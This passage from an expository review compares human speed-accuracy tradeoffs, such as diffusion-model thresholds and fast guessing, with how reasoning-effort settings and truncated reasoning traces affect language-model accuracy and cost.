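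Hanks et al. then put the measured urgency signals into an accumulation model, where the signals acted as a threshold that fell with time. They fitted three quantities to the monkeys' behaviour and kept them the same in both regimes, so only the neural measurements could account for the difference between the speed and accuracy regimes. The model explained 99% of the variation in one monkey's accuracy and response times and 97% in the other's. This is better evidence for selective influence than an ordinary good fit, because the researchers did not fit the difference between the regimes to the choices.

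A model with fixed sensitivity fitted well once the threshold could fall during the decision. This casts doubt on the changes in sensitivity inferred from the same animals with a simpler model. But the evidence comes from two heavily trained animals, and the researchers recorded different neurons in the two regimes.

### Extreme time pressure

The assumption of selective influence is less accurate when people have almost no time to respond. Ratcliff and McKoon report that drift rates fall under very high speed pressure, and suggest that people then take in less of the stimulus.

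Rafiei and Rahnev (2021), in *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model*, tested a wide range of speeds. Twenty people each made 5,000 judgments about which way a striped patch was tilted, after seeing it for 33 milliseconds. The patch had five levels of contrast, and the scoring penalised slow answers to five different degrees. The "extremely slow" setting had no time pressure. At the "extremely fast" setting, 15 of the 20 people averaged 277 milliseconds and did barely better than chance. The researchers left the other five out of their main analysis because they had not hurried enough.

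They first fitted a model in which only the threshold changed with time pressure and only the drift rate changed with contrast. It reproduced the rise of accuracy with response time fairly well at four of the five settings, but at the fastest it predicted slower and more accurate answers than people gave. It also failed to reproduce U-shaped changes, as the pressure eased, in the spread of response times, their skew, and the difference in speed between errors and correct answers. Errors were 13 milliseconds faster than correct answers at the fastest setting, 38 milliseconds faster at the next one, and 51 milliseconds slower when there was no pressure.

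Rafiei and Rahnev then left out the fastest setting and let every quantity in the model vary. Between the "fast" and "extremely slow" settings, the drift rate changed by 2.89 standard deviations and the threshold by 2.45. Psychologists usually count 0.8 as a large effect. Rafiei and Rahnev concluded that the model's quantities may not correspond to separate psychological processes. This is a serious objection to the model as a theory of the mind, but it matters less for predicting error rates, because the simple version was wrong mainly about the timing of errors, and its predictions of their number were far off only at the fastest setting.

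Ratcliff and Kang (2021), in *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects can be explained*, analysed the same data and attributed the U shapes to guessing. Answers that took less than 300 milliseconds were right 52% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. For 19 of the 20 people, the fastest answers came 31 milliseconds after the patch appeared, too soon to be a reaction to it. Ratcliff and Kang therefore added fast guesses to the diffusion model and kept the drift rate for each level of contrast the same at every speed. Their model reproduced all three U shapes, with the following average values.

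| Setting | Share of guesses | Threshold (relative to the slowest setting) | Non-decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely fast | 73.5% | 59% | 356 ms |
| Fast | 20.1% | 59% | 356 ms |
| Medium | 0% | 68% | 382 ms |
| Slow | 0% | 78% | 393 ms |
| Extremely slow | 0% | 100% | 414 ms |

(The two fastest settings share a threshold and a non-decision time because Ratcliff and Kang required it. Some people guessed so often at the fastest setting that the data could not fix separate values.)

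Ratcliff and Kang built their model after seeing the data, and it has 25 adjustable values for each person, compared with 14 in the threshold-only model. Still, the low accuracy of the very fast answers is direct evidence of guessing, whichever model is right. I put more weight on that than on how well either model fits.

Allowing for guesses preserves selective influence but makes errors harder to predict. At the fastest setting, people were wrong 43% of the time. If 73.5% of their answers were guesses, and half of those were wrong, the remaining answers must have been wrong about 25% of the time. A psychologist who had tested only the three slower settings would have found no guesses, and so would have predicted an error rate of about 25% at the fastest setting instead of 43%, even with a perfect forecast of the threshold.

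### Jumps between guessing and deciding

People may also switch abruptly to guessing. Most accumulation models imply that accuracy falls gradually to chance as time pressure gradually increases. *A phase transition model for the speed-accuracy trade-off in response time experiments* (2011) proposes instead that people jump between two modes, one in which they guess and one in which the stimulus controls the answer.

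The model makes two distinctive predictions. The first is hysteresis, which means that the point at which people switch between guessing and deciding carefully depends on which they were already doing. As the reward for speed grows, someone who has been deciding carefully should keep doing so even at a level of reward where someone who has been guessing would still guess. An experiment that gradually changed the rewards for speed and accuracy confirmed this. The second prediction is that people who try to work at a pace between guessing and accurate responding will produce two separate clusters of response times, which a second experiment confirmed.

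Hysteresis means the same instructions can produce two different error rates, depending on what the person was doing before. The monkeys showed something similar on a longer timescale. When Hanks et al. stopped delaying the reward for fast answers, both monkeys kept working slowly for several sessions. One returned to its earlier speed only after the researchers also removed a penalty for errors, and this took 15 more sessions. Habit could explain this without a jump between modes.

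According to *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures when Speed-Accuracy Trade-off is Present*, the phase-transition model fits better than continuous models when error rates are large, but it may not explain other major findings about the speed-accuracy trade-off. A cautious analyst would use a smooth curve only over the range of speeds at which people still respond to the stimulus, and would look for clusters of very fast, chance-level answers to find where that range ends.

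### Reasoning in several steps

All these experiments used quick judgments about a single stimulus. Prystawski and Goodman (2025), in *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, studied time pressure in a task that takes several steps of reasoning. Participants saw a machine with five coloured lights in a chain, where each pair of neighbouring lights either always matched or always differed. They practised on neighbouring pairs until they got at least 15 of 16 questions right twice in a row. They then answered 40 questions about all the pairs, including pairs up to four steps apart that they had never seen together. There were two groups of 81 people. One had 5 seconds per question, and the other had no time limit.

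Prystawski and Goodman expected the time limit to reduce accuracy most on the distant pairs. If hurried people cannot reason step by step, they should fall to chance on those pairs but do nearly as well as without the limit on neighbouring lights, which they had practised. Instead, accuracy fell by a similar amount at every distance, with a slightly larger drop for neighbouring lights. Hurried people seem to have still worked along the chain but made more errors at each step.

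The researchers describe this with a simple model in which every step has the same chance of error. A light can only be on or off, so two errors cancel out, and the final answer is wrong only if the number of errors is odd. The table gives the model's predicted error rates for two illustrative values.

| Steps between the lights | 10% chance of error per step | 20% chance of error per step |
|---|---|---|
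| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 18% | 32% |
| 3 | 24% | 39% |
| 4 | 30% | 44% |

If the model is right, a psychologist could measure hurried people's error rate on one-step questions and use it to predict their error rate on four-step questions. The prediction also depends on how often a later error cancels an earlier one, which is rare in tasks with many possible wrong answers. If errors never cancelled, a 20% chance of error at each step would make 59% of four-step answers wrong.

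The experiment does not establish how people reasoned. Prystawski and Goodman point out that careful reasoning that stops when time runs out might produce the same results. They also counted missed deadlines as wrong answers, so the measured errors include slow reasoning as well as faulty reasoning. The group that later faced the time limit was already slower at the end of training, when neither group had a limit (a median of 3.22 seconds, compared with 2.50), so the two groups may have differed from the start.

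The task also offered no tempting shortcut. In the experiments on logical arguments that Prystawski and Goodman review, a time limit made people rely more on whether a conclusion was believable than on whether it followed from the premises. A model that assigns a chance of error to each step would not predict those mistakes, because they depend on the content of the argument.

Prystawski and Goodman trained 20 small language models on the same chains of lights to show how a reasoner might make more errors without skipping steps. Each model processed its input through eight layers in turn, and the last layer normally gave the prediction. The researchers also took predictions from earlier layers, a method called early readout, so the model still predicted every light along the chain but used less computation for each one.

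Accuracy generally fell with earlier readouts and fell steadily with distance. Predictions from layer 4 resembled those of the hurried people, and predictions from layer 6 resembled those of the unhurried people. The pattern was less consistent in individual chains, and in some, layer 6 was at least as accurate as layer 8. The result does not show that a fast mode would err in the same way, because early readout reduces the computation behind each step, whereas an effort setting mainly changes how much text a model generates.

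### How stable a person's threshold is

A model can predict a person's errors next month, or on another task, only if the person's threshold remains stable. In *Stability and Change in Diffusion Model Parameters over Two Years*, von Krause, Radev and colleagues (2021) tested more than 270 people on four occasions, with 600 word-sorting trials each time. The correlation between people's thresholds on any two occasions was at least 0.83, where 1 would mean a perfect match in people's relative positions and 0 would mean no relation.

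A correlation can be high even when everyone changes in the same way. The average threshold fell after the first session, while the average drift rate rose as people got better at the task. Someone who predicted error rates from the first session could have ranked people well but still been wrong about the rates.

Von Krause and colleagues cite other studies that found less stability, with correlations of about 0.70 over intervals of up to a week and 0.20 to 0.60 over eight months. They attribute their own higher correlations partly to the large number of trials and partly to a statistical method that pulls extreme estimates towards the group average. Their sample also mixed young and old adults, and the correlations were often slightly lower within each age group.

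*Joint Cognitive Models Reveal Sources of Robust Individual Differences in Conflict Processing* (Molloy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined tasks in which irrelevant information can suggest the wrong answer, such as naming the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue. When people repeated the same task between three weeks and about seven months later, their thresholds from the two occasions correlated at 0.23 to 0.53. Thresholds on two different tasks of this type in the same session had an average correlation of 0.28, so the threshold on one task accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the threshold on the other.

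People seem to have a general tendency towards caution, but measuring it takes several tasks. *Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs explain the difficulty* reports that a common factor behind people's thresholds on different tasks had a reliability of 0.60 to 0.85 in nearly all the data sets. This is compatible with weak correlations between single tasks because, by the standard formula for combining tests, averaging six tasks that correlate at 0.28 gives a score with a reliability of 0.70.

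Caution also varies from one occasion to the next in daily life. *Response times in Ecological Momentary Assessment (EMA)* applied the diffusion model to short questionnaires that people answered repeatedly. Lasting differences between people accounted for 39% of the variation in thresholds, the model's measure of caution. The rest was variation within each person over time, including measurement error.

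These studies measured how cautious people usually are, not how far they lower their threshold when told to hurry. A stable threshold at one pace does not guarantee the same error rate at another. The best-supported use of the models is therefore to measure a practised person on one task at several speeds and predict that person's error rate on the same task at speeds in between. Psychologists need new measurements for another task, or for a speed at which the person may start to guess.

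## Finding out what a fast setting changes in the model

When psychologists tell people to hurry, they check that the people did hurry, which they call a manipulation check. Rafiei and Rahnev did this before they left five participants out of their main analysis. An evaluator who compares a model's fast and slow modes also needs a manipulation check, because two settings with different names may produce the same amount of reasoning, and a setting may change things other than the amount of reasoning.

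### How developers build the setting in

Simply asking a model to reason less may have no effect. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes an early test in which researchers told DeepSeek-R1 to reason for a set number of tokens, from 1,000 to 32,000. The model used about 8,000 tokens regardless of the number requested. Developers now use several methods to train models to respond to an effort setting.

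One way to control how much a model reasons is with a keyword. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models trained to reason at three levels. A developer chooses the level by putting a phrase such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. The reasoning traces get longer on average as the level rises.

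Qwen3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, instead has a budget that limits the length of the trace. When the trace reaches the budget, the software running the model stops it and inserts a sentence saying that time is limited and the model has to answer now. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers trained the model on examples with and without a trace, and it could then answer from unfinished reasoning without being trained to do so. The interruption resembles the response-signal procedure, in which the experimenter decides when a person must answer.

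Other developers penalise response length during reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model generates many responses and becomes more likely to produce the ones that score well. Sun and colleagues summarise three versions. DeepSeek-V4's developers trained specialist models with different length penalties, then trained one model to imitate them. Kimi K3 lost points when it exceeded a token budget for each problem. In agent tasks, the budget also covered the text of its tool calls. Inkling received a continuous effort value and lost points for every token.

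DeepSeek (2026) gives the formula for a later model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The system prompt states an effort value b between 1 and 100, and training subtracts a penalty from the score of each response:

penalty = the smaller of C and k(b) × ℓ/L

Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L is a reference length and C is the largest deduction allowed. The price k(b) falls as effort rises:

k(b) = k₀ exp(-(b - b₀)/τ)

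The lowest effort value used in training is b₀, and the penalty at that value is k₀. Raising b by τ cuts the penalty to about 37% of its previous value.

This formula need not lengthen every trace in the same proportion. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, and the chance of getting a question right rises with the length of the trace along the exponential curve λ(1 - exp(-βℓ)), like the one psychologists use for deadlines. The best length is where one more token adds as much to the chance of success as it costs. Below the maximum deduction, this means λβ exp(-βℓ) = k(b)/L, and taking logarithms gives

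ℓ = (b - b₀)/(βτ) + a constant for that question

Raising b by τ therefore adds 1/β tokens to a trace. The same change of setting might add 100 tokens for an easy sum and 2,000 for a hard proof, because 1/β differs between them. A real model will follow this rule only roughly, but an evaluator who tested it only on easy sums could still wrongly conclude that the setting did very little.

None of these methods guarantees that a model will do better on every question at a higher setting. DeepSeek compares responses only with others to the same prompt at the same effort value, so training doesn't reward a high-effort response for being better than a low-effort one. Sun and colleagues make the same point about length-based rewards in general. A model's average score can also fall at a higher setting. On Tau-Bench Airline, a test of customer-service agents, OpenAI found that gpt-oss-20b scored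 32.0% at low effort, 42.6% at medium and 38.0% at high.

### Checking the labels

Two effort labels can select the same setting. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work with company data, lists several cases. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash run at high effort when medium is requested, and GLM 5.3 Flash does so when either low or medium is requested. An evaluator who compared medium with high on Kimi K3 would be testing the same setting twice.

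Changing a setting can also change the prompt. In *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret words such as "some" and "or", capping Qwen3's reasoning trace changes only the number of reasoning tokens. Switching reasoning off, or changing the effort level on gpt-oss, also changes the text around the question, so the study does not use those comparisons to measure the effect of length.

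Small differences in the prompt can affect accuracy even when the model writes no reasoning trace. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) tested models on images and video with reasoning switched off, and again with the prompt for reasoning followed by an empty trace. The two prompts are identical for the Qwen3.5 models but differ by a line or a flag for Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma, which were 2.0 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate with the empty trace.

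The wording of the task also needs to stay fixed. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 used a median of 55 reasoning tokens on a set of coding tasks with the ordinary prompt. Prompts that encouraged it to consider several approaches or to think deeply raised its reasoning about 15-fold, while most changes of effort level have a smaller effect. It completed every task under every prompt.

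Finally, an evaluator needs to know how much two runs differ when the setting stays the same. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 5 with effort set to high and with effort left unspecified, which also means high according to Anthropic's documentation. The model answered 30 problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, five times under each condition. The average response cost 8.0 cents with the explicit setting and 7.0 cents without it, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.2 to 2.0 cents. The median costs were almost equal, at 4.2 and 4.1 cents, so the gap came mainly from the most expensive responses. Moon always queued the explicit request first, which may have contributed to the gap. Whatever the cause, a 15% cost difference between two effort levels would be weak evidence that the levels differ.

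### Choosing a clock

Psychologists measure the time a decision takes in seconds. An evaluator of a language model can count reasoning tokens, all tokens, model calls, seconds or money, and which of two modes counts as faster can depend on the measure.

The number of reasoning tokens is the closest equivalent of decision time, because it covers only the work before the answer. But the reported counts can be coarse. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) notes that OpenAI's o3 reported its reasoning tokens in blocks of 64, which hides most differences between short traces. The count also excludes any reasoning that a model writes into its visible answer.

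Counting all generated tokens solves that problem but leaves out what an agent reads. The model processes the job's growing history again with every call. On DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks, Sun and colleagues found that this input made up 69% to 91% of the cost. The number of calls is a useful measure of time for agents because each call is a chance to run a check or make a mistake, but it doesn't show how much the model does within a call.

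Time in seconds matters most to someone waiting for an answer, but it depends on the hardware and on how busy the servers are. A faster service would therefore shift the whole speed-accuracy curve without changing any answers. Sun and colleagues estimated waiting time from the number of tokens generated and each model's published speed, and priced it at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. Software repairs that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete at any effort level cost an average of $1.24 each in charges at extra-high effort. Including about six minutes of waiting raised the average to $4.62. The second figure assumes that the user does nothing else while waiting.

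Cost puts reading and writing on one scale, which helps buyers, but prices can change even when the model does not. Cost can also rank models differently from the other clocks. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 generated about 130 million tokens on one set of benchmarks, against a median of 63 million for other models, and wrote more slowly than any model it was compared with. Running the benchmarks on Kimi K3 still cost 29% less than running them on GPT-5.6 Sol.

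The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol on the same software repairs at two effort levels, using averages from Sun and colleagues. The charge for generated tokens is the total minus the charge for input.

| Clock | Low effort | Extra-high effort | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 14.7 | 28.4 | 1.9 times |
| Charge for input tokens | $0.17 | $0.60 | 3.5 times |
| Charge for generated tokens | $0.10 | $0.64 | about 6 times |
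| Total charge | $0.27 | $1.24 | 4.5 times |

Extra-high effort is slower by every measure of speed used here. With reasoning off, the measures can give opposite results. GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning off is the fastest mode by reasoning tokens, but it makes many extra calls, so it is slower and more expensive than low effort by the other measures. Its input cost $0.0258 per task, compared with $0.0021 at low effort, and the difference was far more than it saved on reasoning.

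For questions that a model answers in one response, reasoning tokens are the best measure of time for fitting a curve, provided the evaluator also checks the visible answer for extra working. For agents, the evaluator also needs to count calls and total tokens. Seconds and money are more useful later, when someone has to choose a setting.

### A ceiling or a multiplier

Researchers disagree about how the effort setting changes the length of a trace. It might act as a ceiling, which shortens only the traces that would exceed it, or as a multiplier, which scales every trace. Suppose a model at high effort writes 60 tokens on an easy sum and 6,000 on a hard proof. At low effort, a ceiling of 1,000 tokens would produce traces of 60 and 1,000 tokens, while a multiplier of one quarter would produce traces of 15 and 1,500. A fast mode should make extra errors only on questions that need long traces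 if the setting is a ceiling, but could make them on any question if it is a multiplier.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) argues that training determines how much a model reasons about each problem and that the effort setting only limits the total. Hu and Wang gave both gpt-oss models six kinds of reasoning problem at low, medium and high effort, and divided the average trace length at high effort by the average at low. On arithmetic the ratio was about 1.0, so the setting had almost no effect on trace length. The differences between settings were larger on logic and relational problems, which had longer traces to begin with, but still small compared with the differences between tasks.

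Sun and colleagues describe effort as closer to a fixed multiplier. They tested eight models on four benchmarks: AIME 2026, a set of graduate-level science questions, Terminal-Bench and a set of software repairs. For each model and benchmark, they changed the effort level and kept the tasks, prompts and agent software the same. To find out whether a model uses less effort on tasks that are easy for it, they compared costs only on tasks it solved at every level.

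Average cost on Terminal-Bench still rose from low to extra-high effort, by a factor of 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. Across all the comparisons, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Most of the agent results came from one run per task, but Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in DeepSWE's records, which had four runs per task at each level. Average cost in those records rose with each increase in effort for all five models they examined.

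Some of the extra work was checking. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest reasoning levels, the average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3.

The increase varied widely between models and benchmarks, so "fixed" is too strong a word for these results. The tasks were also not all easy, since a mathematics or science question counted as solved if a model answered it correctly just once in ten or four attempts.

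Part of the disagreement comes from the tasks. A model that needs only a few tokens to do a sum has little reasoning to cut. On harder problems, the setting strongly affects the accuracy of the gpt-oss models. OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b, without tools, answered 50.4% of the AIME 2025 problems correctly at low effort and 92.5% at high effort. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested models on problems that require finding the best explanation. High effort raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b from 53.8% to 69.2% on the hardest third of the problems but did not clearly improve it on the easiest.

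The studies also used different measures. Hu and Wang counted the tokens in single traces, while Sun and colleagues added up the cost of whole jobs, which grows when an agent makes more calls, even if it reasons no longer in each. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because in the table above GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly twice as many calls and generated about six times as many tokens, or about three times as many per call. Differences between the models may explain the rest, since gpt-oss was not among the eight that Sun and colleagues tested, and developers implement effort settings in different ways.

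One result for gpt-oss itself is evidence against the effort setting being a simple ceiling on trace length. *BiasTrace* (2026) found that gpt-oss-120b's traces on questions about social stereotypes averaged 86 tokens at medium effort and 24 at low. The medium-effort traces were probably too short to have reached a ceiling, yet the low setting shortened them by nearly three-quarters.

In the drift diffusion model, lowering the threshold speeds up hard decisions more than easy ones, so the model predicts neither a ceiling nor a constant multiplier. With noise of 1, halving the threshold from 1 to 0.5 makes easy decisions (with a drift rate of 3) 2.2 times as fast and hard ones (with a drift rate of 0.5) 3.8 times as fast. The ratio of about 1.0 that Hu and Wang found on arithmetic does not fit a lower threshold, unless most of each trace is fixed text, such as a restatement of the question.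 That text would correspond to non-decision time.

An evaluator can compare these accounts by plotting each question's average trace length at low effort against its average length at high effort. If the fast setting imposes a ceiling, short traces have the same length at both levels, and long ones stop at a limit at low effort. If it applies a multiplier, high-effort traces are longer by the same factor for every question. If it lowers a threshold, that factor grows with the question's difficulty.

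### Trace length and human response times

Token counts would be a more convincing substitute for response times if they measured the same thing in a model that seconds measure in a person. Hu and Wang review a debate on this question that began in 2025, when de Varda and colleagues compared the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces with human response times on seven reasoning tasks. Problems that took people longer also tended to get longer traces. The correlation averaged 0.57 across problems within a task and was 0.97 across task averages.

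Three replies warned against concluding that people and models reason in the same way:

- Vankov and colleagues changed the effort setting on gpt-oss-120b and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. They also found long traces for trivial sums such as 2 + 2, and suggested that the model had learned to be wordy instead of adjusting its work to the problem.
- Yueqing Hu, who is also an author of the effort study, argued that a trace may help a model reach its answer without describing the computation that produced it.
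- Dujmović argued that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism.

De Varda and colleagues replied that they were claiming a similarity in how much work problems require of people and models, not in the steps each takes. The data support this much weaker claim. For example, having to carry a digit slowed people down on sums written in numerals but had no clear effect on sums written in words. Hu and Wang found the same pattern in the trace lengths of gpt-oss-120b, though not in those of the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The larger model's pattern would be hard to explain by wordiness alone.

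Hu and Wang also found that the correlation between tasks stayed at about 0.89 at all three effort levels. They take this as a sign that the similarity is built in during training. But an effort setting that barely changes the traces can hardly change the correlation. Even a setting that multiplied every trace's length by the same number would not change the correlation, because they correlated the logarithms of length and time.

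The ranking of problems by difficulty is the most useful part of this work for predicting errors. Human response times could help an evaluator choose a mixture of easy and hard questions. These times do not show that a model's errors rise at the same rate as a person's when both have less time, because de Varda and colleagues compared different problems and did not hurry anyone.

### Whether the model reasons at all

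Average trace length can rise because the model writes longer traces or because it writes a trace on more of the questions. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, measured the second effect in Claude Opus 5. They gave it 18 dilemmas, such as a choice between fairness and the greatest total benefit, and asked for a one-letter answer. They posed each dilemma 40 times at each effort level.

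| Effort level | Responses with reasoning, out of 720 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0% |
| Medium | 0 | 0% |
| High | 24 | 3.3% |
| Extra high | 81 | 11.2% |
| Max | 157 | 21.8% |

On these prompts, the model reasoned equally often at low and medium effort, so comparing the two would show nothing about the effect of reasoning. If every trace were 500 tokens long, the average over all responses would rise from 17 tokens at high effort to 109 at max only because more responses had a trace. An evaluator should therefore report the share of responses with a trace and the average length of those traces separately. In *BiasTrace*, for example, the median trace of gpt-oss-120b at low effort was zero tokens, so its average of 24 described few responses.

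This pattern resembles the fast-guess model, in which a hurried person skips the evidence on some trials and answers the rest normally. But an answer without a reasoning trace is not necessarily a guess, because the network has already processed the question before it writes its first word. Won and colleagues could check for one kind of guess by swapping the order of the two options, since a model that ignores the content tends to give the same letter either way. Claude Opus 5 mostly gave the same letter on at most one of the 18 dilemmas at each level, including the two levels at which it never reasoned, and its choices were about equally consistent across levels.

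Other models came closer to guessing. When Won and colleagues used software that restricted DeepSeek-V4-Flash's reasoning, the model mostly gave the same letter in both orders of the answer options on all 18 dilemmas. With reasoning enabled, it did so on only four. An indifferent model would do so on about six by chance. The dilemmas have no correct answers, so these results measure whether a model responds to the content, not how often it is wrong.

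The fast-guess model also assumes that guesses are equally likely on easy and hard questions, but AI models skip reasoning more selectively. At maximum effort, Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned on 32 of 40 attempts at one dilemma and on none of the attempts at nine others. If a model skips reasoning mainly on questions it can answer correctly without it, its answers without a reasoning trace could be more accurate than those with one, so a fair test compares the two kinds of answer on the same question.

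Closed models make that comparison harder. Moon notes that when a response comes with no reasoning trace and no reported reasoning tokens, an outsider cannot tell whether reasoning was disabled or the model could have reasoned but didn't. The share of responses that use reasoning also depends heavily on the prompt. Won and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8, with the same reasoning settings, reasoned on 21% of the dilemmas in Korean and 78% in English. An evaluator therefore has to measure the share on the prompts that the published error rate will cover.

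## Tracing accuracy against the length of reasoning

An effort setting has only a few levels, so running a model at each one gives a few points on its speed-accuracy curve. Researchers can fill in the rest by stopping the model partway through its reasoning trace and making it answer. The resulting curve shows what the model could have answered after any amount of reasoning, but not how it performs at a lower effort setting.

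### Stopping a trace and forcing an answer

The procedure has five steps:

1. Let the model reason about each question until it finishes, and save the trace.
2. Choose some lengths, such as 0, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens.
3. At each length, check whether the trace had already ended. If it had, keep the model's own answer. If not, discard the rest of the trace, add the marker that ends the reasoning, and have the model answer from what remains.
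4. Record the accuracy of finished and unfinished runs separately, along with the share that had finished.
5. Repeat with new traces, because the model writes a different one each time.

*LLM Complexity* (2026) uses this method with one trace of up to 16,000 tokens per problem. Because it cuts the same trace at every length, the difference between two points comes from the extra reasoning rather than from random variation between runs.

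If the evaluator doesn't force an answer, the curve mostly shows how often the model finishes. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) splits accuracy at a token limit into two parts:

accuracy = share finished × accuracy of finished runs + share unfinished × accuracy of unfinished runs

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, nearly all runs cut off at 128 tokens contained no answer, so their accuracy was close to zero. At 512 tokens, finished runs were right 99.0% of the time, and unfinished runs were right about 31.8% of the time after software recovered partial answers from them.

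Measured accuracy also depends on how the evaluator gets the forced answer. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, cut the traces of seven models on five multiple-choice tests. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, the models got 71.7% of questions right. Accuracy was 75.8% when Jev, a different model that scores the options without writing any text, answered from the unfinished traces instead. Some of that gain came from Jev's own knowledge, since it got 68.0% right without seeing any trace, compared with 53.4% for the original models. An evaluator should therefore use the same method to get answers at every length and describe it alongside the curve.

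At the long end of the curve, the evaluator's token limit may cut off some runs before they finish. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), the limit was 32,768 tokens. Fewer than 1% of runs reached it on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, but the four reasoning models reached it in 7% to 11% of runs on the harder AIME problems. The accuracy of "full" runs on AIME is therefore slightly lower than those models could achieve with a higher limit.

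Stopping a model's reasoning early can make its answers more accurate than letting it reason freely. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) cut off reasoning at limits from 0 to 28,000 tokens and then had the model write its code. Accuracy usually rose sharply over the first few thousand tokens and then flattened, but three small models did better at some limits than when they reasoned freely. Many of the free runs that ran out of tokens before answering had got stuck in loops, and stopping the reasoning earlier left room for an answer.

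### Deadlines and anytime algorithms

The method closely resembles the response-signal procedure, in which people have to answer when they hear a tone. A run that finishes before the cut is like a person who has already decided and is waiting for the tone. But people in these experiments know the tone is coming, whereas a model usually has no warning that its trace will be cut.

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, tested whether it helps to warn a model of its token limit. They told Qwen3-14B its limit and asked it to adapt its strategy. On graduate-level science questions, it stayed within a stated limit of 512 tokens only 1.9% of the time. Raising the stated limit to 16,384 tokens increased the median reasoning trace only from 3,741 tokens to 3,925. The warning made traces 12% to 17% shorter than usual but did not consistently improve the answers when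 reasoning was cut off at a given length.

A simple instruction to be very concise and reach a usable answer quickly worked better. When runs on general-knowledge questions were cut off at 512 tokens, it raised accuracy from 59.7% to 63.5%. More runs finished within that limit, and the unfinished ones were also slightly more accurate. At 2,048 tokens the gain was 1.0 point, and its 95% interval included zero.

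*An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) describes a similar problem in computer science, in which a robot sorts objects on a conveyor belt. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to identify the object, but the time available varies. The paper proposes using anytime algorithms, which give an answer whenever they are interrupted and whose answers improve with time in some well-behaved way. An algorithm's performance profile plots the quality of its answer against computing time.

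Dean and Boddy distinguish several shapes of profile. With one-shot improvement, the algorithm's answer has no value until a certain moment and full value afterwards. With diminishing returns, the answer keeps getting better, but the rate of improvement never increases. A reasoning model allowed to finish has a one-shot profile on each question, because it gives no answer until the end. Forcing it to answer early makes it more like an anytime algorithm.

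When several problems must share computing time and every profile has diminishing returns, the best policy is always to give the next slice of time to the problem whose profile is rising fastest. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the harder case of a system built from several anytime algorithms. Dean and Boddy's analysis assumes that extra time never makes an answer worse. A language model can meet that condition on average even if extra time worsens its answers to particular questions.

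### Fitting a curve to one model

Carlon and colleagues drew curves for five open-weight models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They used the 198 four-option science questions in GPQA Diamond and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers subjects from law to physics and usually offers ten options. To get an answer from an unfinished trace, they ended the reasoning and took the option letter to which the model assigned the highest probability.

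To check this method, they applied it to finished traces, where it matched the model's own answer at least 98.3% of the time. Results were similar when they let the model write a short answer. They also replaced the start of each trace with the start of a trace about a different question. This lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 17.8 points and gpt-oss-20b's by 18.1, so the forced answers depended on reasoning about the question. Random tokens lowered accuracy less than coherent reasoning about the wrong question.

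Qwen3-14B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro shows how an evaluator could use such a curve for prediction. The exponential curve that psychologists use for deadlines needs a starting level, a ceiling and a rate. The starting level here is 50.4%, the accuracy with no reasoning, and the ceiling is 76.8%, the accuracy of full runs. The measurement at 2,048 tokens sets the rate. (Carlon and colleagues did not fit this curve, so the calculation is not theirs.)

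With no reasoning, the model's accuracy is 26.4 points below its ceiling. At 2,048 tokens it is 6.0 points below, which is 23% of the original gap. An exponential curve closes the same proportion of the remaining gap with each equal increase in tokens. Since 512 is a quarter of 2,048, the fraction of the gap left at 512 tokens is the fourth root of 0.23, or about 0.69. The remaining gap is then 18.2 points, so the predicted accuracy is 58.6%.

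| Reasoning tokens | Measured accuracy | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.4% | 50.4% (used to fit the curve) |
| 512 | 60.0% | 58.6% |
| 2,048 | 70.8% | 70.8% (used to fit the curve) |
| 8,192 | 76.6% | 76.7% |
| No limit | 76.8% | 76.8% (used to fit the curve) |

The predicted error rate at 512 tokens is 41.4%, well within the 95% interval around the measured 40.0%. A straight line from 0 to 2,048 tokens would have predicted 44.5%. The match at 8,192 tokens is much weaker evidence, because almost any curve with the right ceiling would be close to the measured rate at that length.

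The same calculation works about as well for the other models. In nine of the ten combinations of model and test, the predicted accuracy at 512 tokens is within about 3 percentage points of the measured accuracy. The exception is gpt-oss-20b on MMLU-Pro, where the curve predicts 58.2% and the measured accuracy is 64.1%.
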